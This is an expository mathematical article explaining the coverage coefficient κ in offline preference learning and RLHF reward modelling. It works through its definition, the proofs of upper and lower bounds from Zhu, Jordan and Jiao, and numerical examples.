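# The coverage coefficient in offline preference learning: how far a policy's features lie from the comparison data

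## Learning a linear reward from comparisons, and choosing a policy from fixed data

In offline preference learning, a machine learning system learns how to act from a fixed set of human comparisons. People look at two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. An engineer fits a numerical reward to those marks, and an algorithm then picks a policy (a rule that assigns a response to every prompt) that does well under the fitted reward. The quality of the policy depends on how many comparisons there were and which responses people compared. The coverage coefficient measures the second factor as the distance between the average features of a policy's responses and a reference point, relative to how much the compared responses differed from each other. It is large when the policy's responses depart from the reference in ways that the comparisons seldom tested.

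The method is best known for its use in training language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) takes InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI described in 2022, as its standard case. Engineers first train a language model on text, then fit a reward model to human rankings of sampled responses, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses score well on the reward model. The coverage coefficient in its present form comes from the paper's theorem about the last two steps.

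Most reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error, usually in a simulator, but an offline learner has only the record of what somebody else tried. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, explain that trial and error is often out of reach when patients, students or users are part of the environment, because accurate simulators of people are hard to build and early experiments on real people can do harm. An offline learner cannot add to its data, so coverage is "inherited, not constructed", as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it.

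### The comparisons and the reward behind them

The dataset holds n comparisons. For each one, a prompt s comes from a fixed distribution ρ, and two responses a₀ and a₁ come from a distribution that may depend on the prompt (in practice, existing models write them). The label y is 1 if the labeller prefers a₁ and 0 if the labeller prefers a₀. Nothing follows the response, and one prompt does not influence the next, so the problem is a contextual bandit. This avoids a difficulty of longer problems. If the probabilities of a policy and of the data differ by up to a factor C at each of H steps, Jiang and Xie's error bound for evaluating the policy by reweighting the data contains the factor Cᴴ.

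The theory gives the unknown reward a simple shape. A feature map φ turns each prompt and response into a list of d numbers, φ(s,a), and the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers,

r(s,a) = θ*·φ(s,a),

where nobody observes the true weights θ*. In a language model, φ is usually the pre-trained network without its last layer. Zhu and colleagues treat φ as known and fixed, and they note that this is a simplification, since in InstructGPT the features could go on changing while the reward model trained. They also assume that no feature vector is longer than some number L, and that θ* is no longer than some number B.

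Labellers never report a reward, only a preference. The link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes preference a matter of chance, with odds that depend on the gap in reward:

P(labeller prefers a₁) = exp(r(s,a₁)) / [exp(r(s,a₀)) + exp(r(s,a₁))] = σ(θ*·x).

Here x = φ(s,a₁) − φ(s,a₀) is the difference between the two feature vectors, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which increases from 0 to 1. Since σ(0) = 1/2, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. The Plackett-Luce model extends this model to rankings of several responses, such as those labellers gave for InstructGPT.

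We use a small example with two features throughout. The true weights are θ* = (2, 1), and the two responses have features φ(s,a₁) = (0.9, 0.4) and φ(s,a₀) = (0.5, 0.6), so their rewards are 2.2 and 1.6. The feature difference is x = (0.4, −0.2), the reward gap is θ*·x = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and σ(0.6) is about 0.65. About 65 labellers in 100 would therefore choose a₁. The other 35 would choose a₀, which has the lower reward, but under the model their choices are not mistakes.

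### Estimating the weights

The usual estimate of θ* is the maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE), the weight vector under which the observed labels were most probable. Writing xᵢ for the feature difference in the i-th comparison, the estimate θ̂ minimises

−Σᵢ [ yᵢ log σ(θ·xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log σ(−θ·xᵢ) ]

over all θ no longer than B. Engineers know this as the cross-entropy loss, and they train reward models with it already.

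The features enter the loss only through the differences xᵢ. Suppose every comparison in the dataset is between those two responses. With enough labels, the MLE will correctly estimate θ·x as 0.6. But the weights (2, 1), (3, 3) and (1, −1) all give 0.6, because they differ from one another by multiples of (1, 2), which is perpendicular to x. More labels on the same pair cannot distinguish them. Suppose a third response, which nobody compared, has features (0.9, 0.9). Its reward is 1.5 higher than that of a₁ under (3, 3), 0.5 higher under the true weights (2, 1), and 0.5 lower under (1, −1).

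Real datasets are rarely so extreme. The comparison covariance records how close they come:

Σ_D = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ xᵢᵀ.

This is a d × d matrix. For any unit vector u in feature space, uᵀΣ_D u is the average squared difference between the compared responses along u. Calling Σ_D a covariance matrix is a little loose, because no mean is subtracted. The curvature of the average loss along u is also proportional to an average of (u·xᵢ)², with weights that depend only on how uncertain each label was. Where uᵀΣ_D u is small, the loss is therefore nearly flat along u, and very different reward weights fit the labels about equally well. For ordinary offline data, Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, pictures the feature vectors as a cloud that is thin in directions where the covariance matrix has a small eigenvalue. For comparisons, a poorly covered direction is one along which the two responses in a pair hardly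 ever differ. In the small case, Σ_D has eigenvalue 0.2 along x and 0 along (1, 2).

Zhu and colleagues turn this into a statement about θ*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights satisfy

√[ (θ* − θ̂)ᵀ (Σ_D + λI) (θ* − θ̂) ] ≤ f.

Here λ is a small positive constant, I is the identity matrix, and the confidence radius f shrinks roughly like √(d/n) when λ is small enough. The weights that satisfy the inequality fill an ellipsoid around θ̂. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the compared responses differed a lot and long in directions the comparisons covered poorly.

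### Why the highest estimate misleads, and what pessimism does

The aim is a good policy, and accurate weights matter only so far as they lead to one. The measure of success is the suboptimality of the chosen policy π̂, the average true reward that it gives up against the best policy π*:

SubOpt(π̂) = E_{s∼ρ}[ r(s,π*(s)) − r(s,π̂(s)) ].

The obvious procedure, choosing the policy with the highest estimated reward, can favour a response because it is good or because its reward is overestimated. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this effect a spurious correlation. The same data determine both the errors and the choice, so errors that average to zero on any response fixed in advance no longer do so on the chosen one. The problem gets worse as more responses have unreliable estimates. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*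 (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with directly observed rewards. The best option always gives a reward of 1/2 and fills most of the dataset. Each of the others appears rarely and gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If one of them appears once and happens to give 1, its estimated reward is 1 and the procedure chooses it. Gao and colleagues (2022) observed a related effect in language models, called overoptimisation. As training pushes a policy towards a higher score on a learned reward model, the true reward first rises and then falls. Zhu and colleagues connect this finding to the failure of the plain MLE. The connection is plausible, though their theorem concerns a fixed linear model and not the networks in which Gao and colleagues saw the effect.

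Pessimism replaces each estimate with the lowest value consistent with the data, then picks the policy with the highest such value. In the example of Rashidinejad and colleagues, which has A options, the estimate for an option that appears N times is reduced by a penalty of √(log(2A/δ)/(2N)). With ten options and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 1.73 for an option seen once and about 0.05 for one seen a thousand times. This lowers the lucky option's estimate from 1 to −0.73 and the reliable one's from 0.5 to 0.45, so the learner picks the reliable one. Jin and colleagues point out that such a penalty is the exploration bonus of online learning with its sign reversed. An online learner has reason to try uncertain options because the results will resolve the uncertainty, but an offline learner cannot gather more data.

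For a linear reward, the lowest value allowed by the data has an exact form. Write φ̄(π) for E_{s∼ρ}[φ(s,π(s))], the average feature vector of the responses that π gives, and choose a reference vector v to subtract from it. A natural choice is the average features of some baseline response, such as the one an existing model would give. The expected reward of π, counted from the baseline, is then θ*·(φ̄(π) − v). Subtracting the same v from every policy leaves their order alone, although it does change the size of the penalty. The pessimistic value is the minimum of θ·(φ̄(π) − v) over the ellipsoid. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality (and leaving aside the limit B on the length of θ), it equals

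θ̂·(φ̄(π) − v) − f · κ(π).

The first term is the estimated gain over the baseline. The second term is the penalty, and the coverage coefficient is the number that multiplies f in it.

### The definition of the coverage coefficient

In symbols,

κ(π) = ‖ (Σ_D + λI)^(−1/2) ( E_{s∼ρ}[φ(s,π(s))] − v ) ‖₂.

The coverage coefficient κ(π) is computed from z, the average features of π's responses minus those of the baseline's. It is the length of z in the inverse-covariance norm, √(zᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹z), which divides each squared component of z by the variation of the compared pairs in that direction and sums the results before taking the square root. A change of a given size adds little to κ if the compared responses often differed in that direction, and much more if they rarely did. The constant λ keeps κ finite where Σ_D has a zero eigenvalue. Because Σ_D is an average over comparisons, not a sum,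 κ does not shrink merely because the dataset grows. The factor f accounts for sample size. Zhu and colleagues prove that the suboptimality of the pessimistic policy is at most f·κ(π*), up to a constant.

In the small case, let v be the features of a₀, let λ = 0.01, and suppose the estimate is (3, 3) with radius f = 0.5.

| Response | Estimated gain over a₀ | κ | Pessimistic gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
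| a₁, features (0.9, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.6 |
| Uncompared response, features (0.9, 0.9) | 2.1 | 4.50 | −0.15 | 1.1 |

The estimate alone would favour the uncompared response by a wide margin, but the penalty reverses the order because that response's κ is more than four times that of a₁. Almost all of the difference comes from its component along the untested direction (1, 2). With these true weights, the reversal leads to a worse choice, since the uncompared response is better. If the true weights had been (1, −1), which also lie inside the ellipsoid, the reversal would have led to a better choice. Pessimism puts a lower bound on the result, but it passes over good responses when the data provide too little evidence for them.

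### Where the coefficient came from

Coverage conditions predate preference learning, and the early ones did not use features. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, state the classical version, which they credit to work by Munos in 2003. For every distribution over situations and actions that some policy could produce, the density ratio (the probability under that distribution divided by the probability under the data) must stay below a constant C. The older literature calls C the concentrability coefficient, though some authors, including Chen and Jiang, write "concentratability". It is large when some policy can put high probability on situations and actions that are rare in the data.

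Because the condition covers every policy, it amounts to all-policy coverage, which is demanding for a dataset that wasn't designed to provide it. Che gives the example of Go, where almost every position is reachable under some policy, so the constant grows with the number of positions even under uniform sampling. Rashidinejad and colleagues require coverage of only one policy, usually the optimal one. Their single-policy concentrability is the largest density ratio for that policy. With a single prompt and a policy that always gives the same response, it is one divided by that response's share of the data, so a response that makes up a tenth of the dataset has a coefficient of 10. The coefficient is always at least 1, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a value near 1 means the data resemble expert behavior.

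A density ratio treats every response as a separate item, even if it closely resembles others. This is a serious weakness for long texts, because multiplying probabilities over hundreds of words can make the ratio enormous even between two models that write similarly. Using features can avoid this problem. Jin and colleagues assumed that rewards and dynamics are linear in known features, and penalized each action in proportion to √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the dataset plus a multiple of the identity. Their guarantee depends only on the average of this quantity along the optimal policy's path. Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill (2021), in *Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, averaged a policy's features before taking the norm, as in κ. They also allowed any policy to be the comparator, the benchmark for the learned policy. If the data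 cover the best policy badly but a nearly optimal one well, the guarantee against the nearly optimal policy still holds. They also observed that the feature-based quantity can be small when density ratios are large.

All of this work uses data with numerical rewards. In 2023, Zhu and Jiao, who had both worked on the paper with Rashidinejad, joined Jordan in extending the idea to comparisons. They replaced the covariance of the features with the covariance of feature differences, because a preference label depends only on those differences, and introduced the reference vector v. For v = 0, Zhu and colleagues call the result a "single concentratability coefficient" and say that most of the offline literature assumes a bound on it, citing Rashidinejad and colleagues among others. Despite the shared name, the coefficient of Rashidinejad and colleagues is a ratio of probabilities, while κ is a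 length in feature space, so a value of either coefficient does not convert directly into a value of the other.

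## How the coverage coefficient enters the guarantee

Zhu and colleagues prove their guarantee for the pessimistic policy in two steps. They first bound the distance between the estimated weights θ̂ and the true weights θ*, which gives the confidence radius f. They then convert that distance into lost reward, which introduces κ. The proof shows why the coverage of only one policy matters.

Let M = Σ_D + λI, and let z(π) = φ̄(π) − v be the average features of a policy's responses minus the reference vector. For any vector u, ‖u‖_M denotes √(uᵀMu) and ‖u‖_M⁻¹ denotes √(uᵀM⁻¹u). The coverage coefficient is then κ(π) = ‖z(π)‖_M⁻¹.

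### How far the estimate lies from the true weights

Lemma 3.1 of the paper bounds the estimation error. With probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_M ≤ C √[ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² ].

The right-hand side is the confidence radius f. C is a numerical constant that the proof leaves unspecified, and γ is a number between 0 and 1/4 that reflects how informative a single label can be about a gap in reward. The probability is over the labels alone. The lemma treats the prompts and response pairs as fixed, so it doesn't matter how the pairs were chosen, as long as the labels are independent given the pairs. The two responses in a pair can answer different prompts.

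The proof uses the slope and curvature of the loss at θ*. The average loss would have its minimum at θ* if there were unlimited labels, but with n labels, chance gives the loss a nonzero slope there and shifts the minimum. The shift is large if the slope is steep and the curvature is weak.

For the curvature, take the second derivative of the average loss:

(1/n) Σᵢ σ′(θ·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ, where σ′(t) = 1/(2 + e^t + e^(−t)).

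The factor σ′ is 1/4 when the two responses have equal rewards, and it falls as the gap grows in either direction. The limits L on the features and B on the weights keep θ·xᵢ between −2LB and 2LB, so the factor never drops below

γ = 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)),

and the curvature along any direction u is at least γ·uᵀΣ_D u. Zhu and colleagues print LB in place of 2LB when they state the lemma, but their proof uses 2LB, and that is the exponent the argument needs. For LB = 1 the difference is between γ ≈ 0.20 and γ ≈ 0.105.

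The slope at θ* is

g = (1/n) Σᵢ [σ(θ*·xᵢ) − yᵢ] xᵢ.

Each bracket is the gap between the probability that the labeller would prefer a₁ and what the labeller did. It averages to zero, and its variance is at most 1/4. Because the labels are independent, the expected value of ‖g‖²_M⁻¹ is at most

(1/4n²) Σᵢ xᵢᵀM⁻¹xᵢ = (1/4n) trace(M⁻¹Σ_D) ≤ d/(4n).

The trace is a sum of d terms of the form μ/(μ + λ), one for each eigenvalue μ of Σ_D. Each term is at most 1, so the trace is at most d, which is how the dimension enters the guarantee. A standard tail inequality for sums of squares then turns this bound on the average into one that holds with probability 1 − δ, with d replaced by a multiple of d + log(1/δ).

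The estimation error in the M norm barely depends on how evenly the comparisons cover the feature space. Along a poorly covered direction the loss is nearly flat, so noise in its gradient shifts the estimate further. That noise is also smaller, because pairs that hardly differ along the direction contribute little to it. The matrix Σ_D controls both effects, and they cancel in the M norm. Poor coverage matters only when the estimated weights are used to value a policy.

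To combine the two parts, let w = θ̂ − θ*. The estimate minimises the loss, so the loss at θ̂ is no higher than at θ*. Moving from θ* to θ̂ changes the loss by at least g·w + (γ/2)·wᵀΣ_D w, and therefore

(γ/2)·wᵀΣ_D w ≤ −g·w ≤ ‖g‖_M⁻¹ · ‖w‖_M.

The left side contains Σ_D and the right side contains M. Adding (γ/2)λ|w|² to both sides lets us write both in terms of M, and since θ̂ and θ* each have norm at most B, the added term is at most 2γλB². Solving the resulting quadratic inequality in ‖w‖_M gives the lemma. The λB² term appears because M includes λ.

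The curvature formula is this simple because the reward is linear. When the reward is nonlinear in its parameters, the second derivative of the loss has an additional term. Zhu and colleagues extend the lemma to that case, but their bound includes an amount that does not shrink as n grows, and they leave open how to remove it.

### The lowest value in the confidence ellipsoid

The confidence ellipsoid has half-width f/√(μ + λ) along an eigenvector of Σ_D with eigenvalue μ. In the two-feature example, where f = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, the half-width is 1.09 along the compared difference x = (0.4, −0.2) and 5 along the untested direction (1, 2).

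In the shorthand, the pessimistic value of a policy is

Ĵ(π) = θ̂·z(π) − f·κ(π).

Every θ in the ellipsoid has the form θ̂ − M^(−1/2)q, where q has length at most f. The gain θ·z(π) is lowest when q has length f and points in the same direction as M^(−1/2)z(π), so the worst weights are θ̂ − (f/κ(π))·M⁻¹z(π).

The worst weights differ from policy to policy, so a pessimistic learner evaluates each policy under its own worst weights instead of optimising a single pessimistic reward function. In the example, with θ̂ = (3, 3), the worst weights are about (0.67, −1.39) for the uncompared response and about (2.02, 3.49) for a₁. They give the pessimistic gains found earlier, −0.15 and 0.11.

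Zhu and colleagues also restrict the weights in the ellipsoid to those with norm at most B, which the formula omits. The minimum over this smaller set can be higher than the formula gives. The guarantee holds with or without this restriction, because both sets contain θ* whenever the lemma holds and neither extends beyond the ellipsoid.

### Why only the comparator's coverage remains

Let J(π) be the true expected reward of π, and let J′(π) = θ*·z(π) be its true gain over the baseline. The two differ by the same constant for every policy. The pessimistic policy π̂ is the one with the highest Ĵ. Its suboptimality splits into three differences:

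J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J′(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J′(π̂)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest pessimistic value of all policies, π* included. Nor can the last one, provided that θ* lies in the ellipsoid: Ĵ(π̂) is the lowest gain that any weights in the ellipsoid give π̂, and J′(π̂) is the gain that one particular member of the ellipsoid gives it. This leaves the first bracket, which concerns π* alone. Inserting the formula for Ĵ gives

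J′(π*) − Ĵ(π*) = (θ* − θ̂)·z(π*) + f·κ(π*).

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, (θ* − θ̂)·z(π*) is at most ‖θ* − θ̂‖_M · ‖z(π*)‖_M⁻¹, which is at most f·κ(π*). So with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2f·κ(π*).

This is Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues, who state it without the factor of 2 that their proof produces. Since C is unspecified, the factor matters only if you put in numbers.

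The coefficient κ(π*) appears twice in this calculation because the estimate may undervalue the optimal policy by up to f·κ(π*), and the penalty then lowers its value by another f·κ(π*). Either effect can lead the learner to choose a worse policy. The coverage of the chosen policy π̂ drops out because the penalty f·κ(π̂) is at least as large as any overestimate of π̂ that the ellipsoid allows. The chosen policy may still have a large κ if its estimated gain is large enough to outweigh the penalty. Without the penalty, an overestimate of up to f·κ(π̂) would stay in the bound, and the guarantee would depend on the coverage of whatever policy the learner chose.

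In the two-feature example, the optimal choice is the uncompared response, with a true gain of 1.1, and the pessimistic choice is a₁, with a true gain of 0.6. The three brackets are 1.25, −0.26 and −0.49, which add up to the actual loss of 0.50. The theorem's bound on the loss is 2 × 0.5 × 4.50 = 4.50, nine times the actual loss. The bound is this loose partly because the estimate erred in favour of the uncompared response, while the bound must also hold when the estimate errs against it, and partly because the bound drops the two negative brackets.

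### Comparing with any policy

At no point did the proof use the fact that π* is optimal. Zhu and colleagues remark that any other policy can take its place on both sides. The probability 1 − δ does not suffer from considering many policies at once, because the only random event in the proof is that the ellipsoid contains θ*, and this event does not involve any policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

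J(π̂) ≥ max over π of [ J(π) − 2f·κ(π) ].

In this form of the guarantee, a policy with lower reward can give a stronger bound if the comparison data cover it better. Suppose f = 0.05, the optimal policy earns 1.0 with κ = 10, and another policy earns 0.9 with κ = 1. The optimal policy gives a bound of only 1.0 − 1.0 = 0, while the other gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The learned policy is guaranteed the larger of the two values, and we don't need to know in advance which policy gives it.

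If v is the average feature vector of an existing policy, that policy has z = 0 and κ = 0. With probability 1 − δ, the learned policy is then at least as good as the existing one, however few comparisons there are. With very little data, the theorem guarantees little more than this. In the example, the guarantee is 0.6 − 0.98 = −0.38 for a₁ and 1.1 − 4.50 = −3.40 for the uncompared response, so the best available guarantee is the baseline's, which is 0.

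The labels can supply a better bound. When θ* lies in the ellipsoid, the last bracket in the split is never positive, so the true gain of π̂ is at least Ĵ(π̂), which is 0.11 in the example. The learner can compute this number, but not the bound 2f·κ(π*), because π* is unknown. However, κ does not depend on the labels, so an engineer who has the features can compute it for any candidate policy as soon as the response pairs are fixed, before paying anyone to label them.

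### What the bound amounts to in numbers

Take d = 100 features, δ = 0.05 and n = 10,000 comparisons, ignore the λ term, and set γ and the overall constant (with its factor of 2) to 1. Then log(1/δ) is about 3.0 and the radius is √(103/10,000), or about 0.10. An optimal policy with κ = 1 gives a bound of about 0.10 on the lost reward, and one with κ = 10 gives a bound of about 1.0. The radius shrinks with the square root of n, so undoing a tenfold increase in κ takes a hundred times as many comparisons. To guarantee a loss of at most ε, the number needed is

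n ≈ κ²·(d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²ε²).

For ε = 0.1, this is about 10,300 comparisons at κ = 1 and about 1.03 million at κ = 10. Raising the confidence level by reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 increases the requirement by less than 5 per cent.

These constants are illustrative and make the method look better than it is. γ cannot be 1, because its maximum is 1/4. With LB = 1, γ is about 0.105, and using that value instead of 1 multiplies the required number of comparisons by about 90. The absolute figures therefore mean little, but the ratio between the two cases does not depend on the constants. The ratio holds only if the extra comparisons are of the same kind as the old ones, so that Σ_D, and therefore κ, stays the same. Comparisons of a different kind can lower κ directly. Zhu and colleagues point out that someone who can choose new pairs would look for those whose feature difference has the largest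 inverse-covariance norm, because the existing data cover these worst.

If Σ_D is invertible, the theorem holds with λ = 0. Otherwise Zhu and colleagues suggest λ = (d + log(1/δ))/(B²γ²n), which makes the two terms under the root in f equal and so enlarges f by a factor of only √2. A larger λ lowers κ but raises f. Suppose that no compared pair differs along some unit vector u, and that z(π*) has a component c along u. Then κ(π*) is at least |c|/√λ and f is at least C·B·√λ, so their product is at least C·B·|c| for every λ and every n. More labels on the same pairs cannot lower the bound below this value, because they contain no information about the weight along u, which is limited only by the assumption that it is no larger than B.

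### Whether any method could do better

An upper bound may be large because the problem is hard or because the proof is wasteful. To find out which, Zhu and colleagues consider all problems in which κ(π*) is at most some number Λ, with v = 0 and λ = 0. Their Theorem 3.10 gives a lower bound for this class. Whatever rule a learner uses, pessimistic or not, the class contains a problem on which the rule loses at least

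C·Λ·√(d/n),

for a different constant C, provided that d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n is large enough. The upper bound has the same dependence on coverage, dimension and sample size.

The hard problems make the reward of one response difficult to learn by including that response in few comparisons. There are S = d/3 equally likely prompts, each with three possible responses and its own block of three features. Response a₁ has a 1 in the first feature of the block, a₂ has a 1 in the second, and a₃ has only zeros, so its reward is 0. No response uses the third feature, whose weight is set so that the weights sum to zero, as Zhu and colleagues require of θ. For each prompt, a share 2/Λ² of the comparisons is between a₁ and a₃, and the rest are between a₂ and a₃. The reward of a₂ is always 1/d + Δ for a small gap Δ. The reward of a₁ is either 1/d, which is Δ less than that of a₂, or 1/d + 2Δ, which is Δ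 more. The choice between these two rewards is separate for each prompt, so there are 2^S problems in all.

To choose well, the learner must infer the reward of a₁ at every prompt from the few comparisons that include it. Each prompt has 2n/(SΛ²) such comparisons, which equals 2/Δ² when Δ = Λ√(S/n). Distinguishing two rewards that differ by 2Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² labels, and 2/Δ² is few enough to leave a sizeable chance of error at each prompt. Each error reduces the reward by Δ, and since S is proportional to d, the average loss is on the order of Λ√(d/n).

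Suppose d = 9, Λ = 10 and n = 120,000, so that Δ = 0.05. Each of the three prompts has 40,000 comparisons, but only 800 of them involve a₁. Labellers prefer a₁ to a₃ with probability 0.528 if a₁ is the worse choice and 0.553 if it is the better one. The share of the 800 labels that favour a₁ has a standard deviation of about 0.018, so if the two settings are equally likely, even the best rule picks the wrong response about a quarter of the time. The other 39,200 comparisons don't help because they concern a₂. Because so few comparisons involve a₁, the coverage coefficient is about 7.1 if a₁ is the best response to every prompt, compared with about 1.01 if a₂ is.

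The 2023 conference version of the proof by Zhu and colleagues used four responses per prompt, and the features of one were the sum of the features of two others. Those two both had positive rewards, so the combined response was the best in every problem, and a learner could always pick it and lose nothing. In a later version, Zhu and colleagues use the three responses described here and thank Kihui Lee for finding mistakes in the earlier proof. The theorem still assumes only that n is at least a multiple of dΛ², but the construction requires weight vectors no longer than 1, and for that n must be at least a multiple of d²Λ².

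The upper bound contains a factor of 1/γ that the lower bound lacks. In the hard problems, the feature and weight vectors have length at most 1, so 1/γ is below 10 and counts as a constant. In general, however, 1/γ grows roughly like e^(2LB), and at LB = 5 it is about 22,000. Zhu and colleagues' claim that pessimistic estimation is optimal up to constant factors therefore holds for a fixed limit on the rewards, but the two theorems do not establish whether larger rewards make the problem as much harder as the upper bound allows. The lower bound also concerns only the worst problem in a class. A particular problem with κ = 10 can be much easier, just as the two-feature example was easier than its bound implied.

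Coverage matters even without a linear reward or pessimism. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound for every method that learns only from pairwise preferences between responses sampled from a fixed base policy, including direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. This bound also depends on coverage and dimension, but its coverage term relates the base policy to the target policy and differs from κ. If a different model wrote the responses, that model's coverage replaces the base policy's.

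### Rankings of several responses

Labellers often rank more than two responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the comparison covariance becomes the average over all of them:

Σ_D = 2/(K(K − 1)n) · Σᵢ Σ_(j<k) (φᵢⱼ − φᵢₖ)(φᵢⱼ − φᵢₖ)ᵀ,

where φᵢⱼ is the feature vector of the j-th response in the i-th ranking, and n now counts rankings. The definition of κ and the three-way split stay as they were. Only f changes, and it depends on how the engineer estimates the weights.

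InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs and treated every pair as a separate comparison. Zhu and colleagues prove the same bound for this estimator as for pairwise data. The alternative is to maximise the likelihood of the whole ranking under the Plackett-Luce model. Their bound for that estimator replaces d + log(1/δ) with K⁴(d + log(1/δ)) and uses γ = e^(−4LB). The K⁴ factor is under the square root, so it multiplies the radius by up to K², which is 16 for K = 4 and 81 for K = 9.

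Zhu and colleagues think that the factor comes from a loose analysis, and their other evidence favours the full likelihood over splitting. With many rankings, the full likelihood's estimate has the smaller variance. They also simulated both methods with three random features, K = 4 and K = 9, and between 10 and 500 rankings. Both estimates converged as the number of rankings grew, but the full likelihood had the smaller error, and its advantage was greater at K = 9. The theory treats K as a small constant in any case, since people find it hard to rank many items at once, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation of no more than seven.

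Suppose that labellers in the two-feature example rank all three responses instead of comparing only a₁ with a₀. The ranking adds two pairs that differ along the previously untested direction. With λ = 0.01, the coefficient of the formerly uncompared response falls from 4.50 to 1.36. The coefficient of a₁ rises from 0.98 to 1.35, because Σ_D now averages over three pairs and only one of them is a₁ with a₀.

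## What the coefficient measures and what values it takes

The coverage coefficient κ is the distance from the reference vector to a policy's average features, measured in units that depend on the comparison data (a Mahalanobis distance). Along each eigenvector of Σ_D, the unit is the root-mean-square difference between the two responses' features in a compared pair. If that difference is 0.1 along one eigenvector, and the policy's average features differ from the reference vector by 0.5 along that eigenvector only, κ is 5. We first assume that λ = 0 and Σ_D is invertible, and return to λ at the end.

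### Squared components divided by eigenvalues

Let u₁, …, u_d be perpendicular unit eigenvectors of Σ_D, with eigenvalues μ₁, …, μ_d. In these coordinates the coefficient becomes a sum over directions:

κ(π)² = Σⱼ (uⱼ·z(π))² / μⱼ.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons, 990 with feature difference (1, 0) and 10 with feature difference (0, 1). Σ_D is then diagonal, with eigenvalues 0.99 and 0.01. The three targets z in the table all have length 1.

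| Target z | κ² | κ | n/κ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/0.99 = 1.01 | 1.0 | 990 |
| (0, 1) | 1/0.01 = 100 | 10 | 10 |
| (1, 1)/√2 | 0.5/0.99 + 0.5/0.01 = 50.5 | 7.1 | 19.8 |

The last column gives the effective number of comparisons. For a target along one of the axes, this equals the number of comparisons along that axis. For the diagonal target it is only about 20, although 1,000 comparisons are relevant to the policy's value. That value depends on the sum of the two weights divided by √2, and the second weight is estimated from only 10 comparisons. Dividing by √2 halves the variance that this weight contributes, so the 10 comparisons count as 20.

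A small component along a rarely tested direction is enough to raise κ. The target (0.995, 0.1) is about six degrees from (1, 0), but its κ² is 2, compared with 1.01 for (1, 0).

The eigenvectors of Σ_D can be combinations of features. Suppose the two features are a response's length and its politeness, and each has a mean squared difference of 1 over the compared pairs. If the longer response was nearly always the more polite one, the product of the two differences might average 0.9. Σ_D then has eigenvalue 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1). A policy whose responses are one unit longer and one unit more polite than the reference has κ = 1.03. If they are one unit longer but one unit less polite, κ is 4.5, and if they are only longer, it is 2.3. The last two values are higher because labellers seldom had to choose between a longer response and a more polite one, even though both features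 varied a good deal.

When there is one prompt and each response has its own feature, Zhu and colleagues note that Σ_D is the Laplacian matrix of a graph with a node for each response and an edge for each compared pair. Each edge can be treated as an electrical resistor whose resistance is one divided by the pair's share of the comparisons. For a policy that always gives response A, measured from a reference that always gives response C, κ² is then the effective resistance between A and C. If 99 per cent of comparisons are between A and B and 1 per cent are between B and C, the two resistances add up to 1.01 + 100, and κ is about 10. A and C are linked only through B, and nearly all of the resistance comes from the rarely compared pair, B and C.

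### The largest error that the comparisons leave open

The same number has a second definition, in terms of mistakes in the reward. Let w = θ − θ* be the error in some candidate weights θ. The candidate misjudges the policy's gain over the reference by w·z(π), and it misjudges the reward gap in the i-th pair by w·xᵢ. Then

κ(π) = max over w ≠ 0 of |w·z(π)| / √[ (1/n) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ)² ].

If a linear reward has error w in its weights, its root-mean-square error on the compared pairs is √(wᵀΣ_D w). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in the policy's value, |w·z(π)|, is at most κ(π) times this, with equality when w is a multiple of Σ_D⁻¹z(π). So κ(π) is the largest possible ratio of the error in the policy's value to the root-mean-square error on the compared pairs.

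If a reward model's gaps have a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the compared pairs, its estimate of the policy's gain can be off by up to 0.1κ. In the example with 1,000 comparisons, this limit is 0.10 for the target (1, 0), 0.71 for the diagonal and 1.0 for (0, 1). The worst error for the diagonal target is proportional to (1, 99), so it is almost entirely in the second weight. An error only in the first weight, with the same root-mean-square size on the compared pairs, would shift the estimate by 0.07. The coefficient gives the worst case, and a particular reward model may do much better.

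This definition also makes sense for nonlinear rewards, because it refers only to errors, not features. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of it for any class of reward functions. For a given prompt and response, the paper compares two functions from the class by dividing their squared difference there by their mean squared difference over the data, and it calls the largest such ratio D². For linear rewards, under mild conditions, D² is the squared inverse-covariance norm of φ(s,a). The paper's coverage measure averages D² over a policy's responses, whereas κ averages the features before taking a norm.

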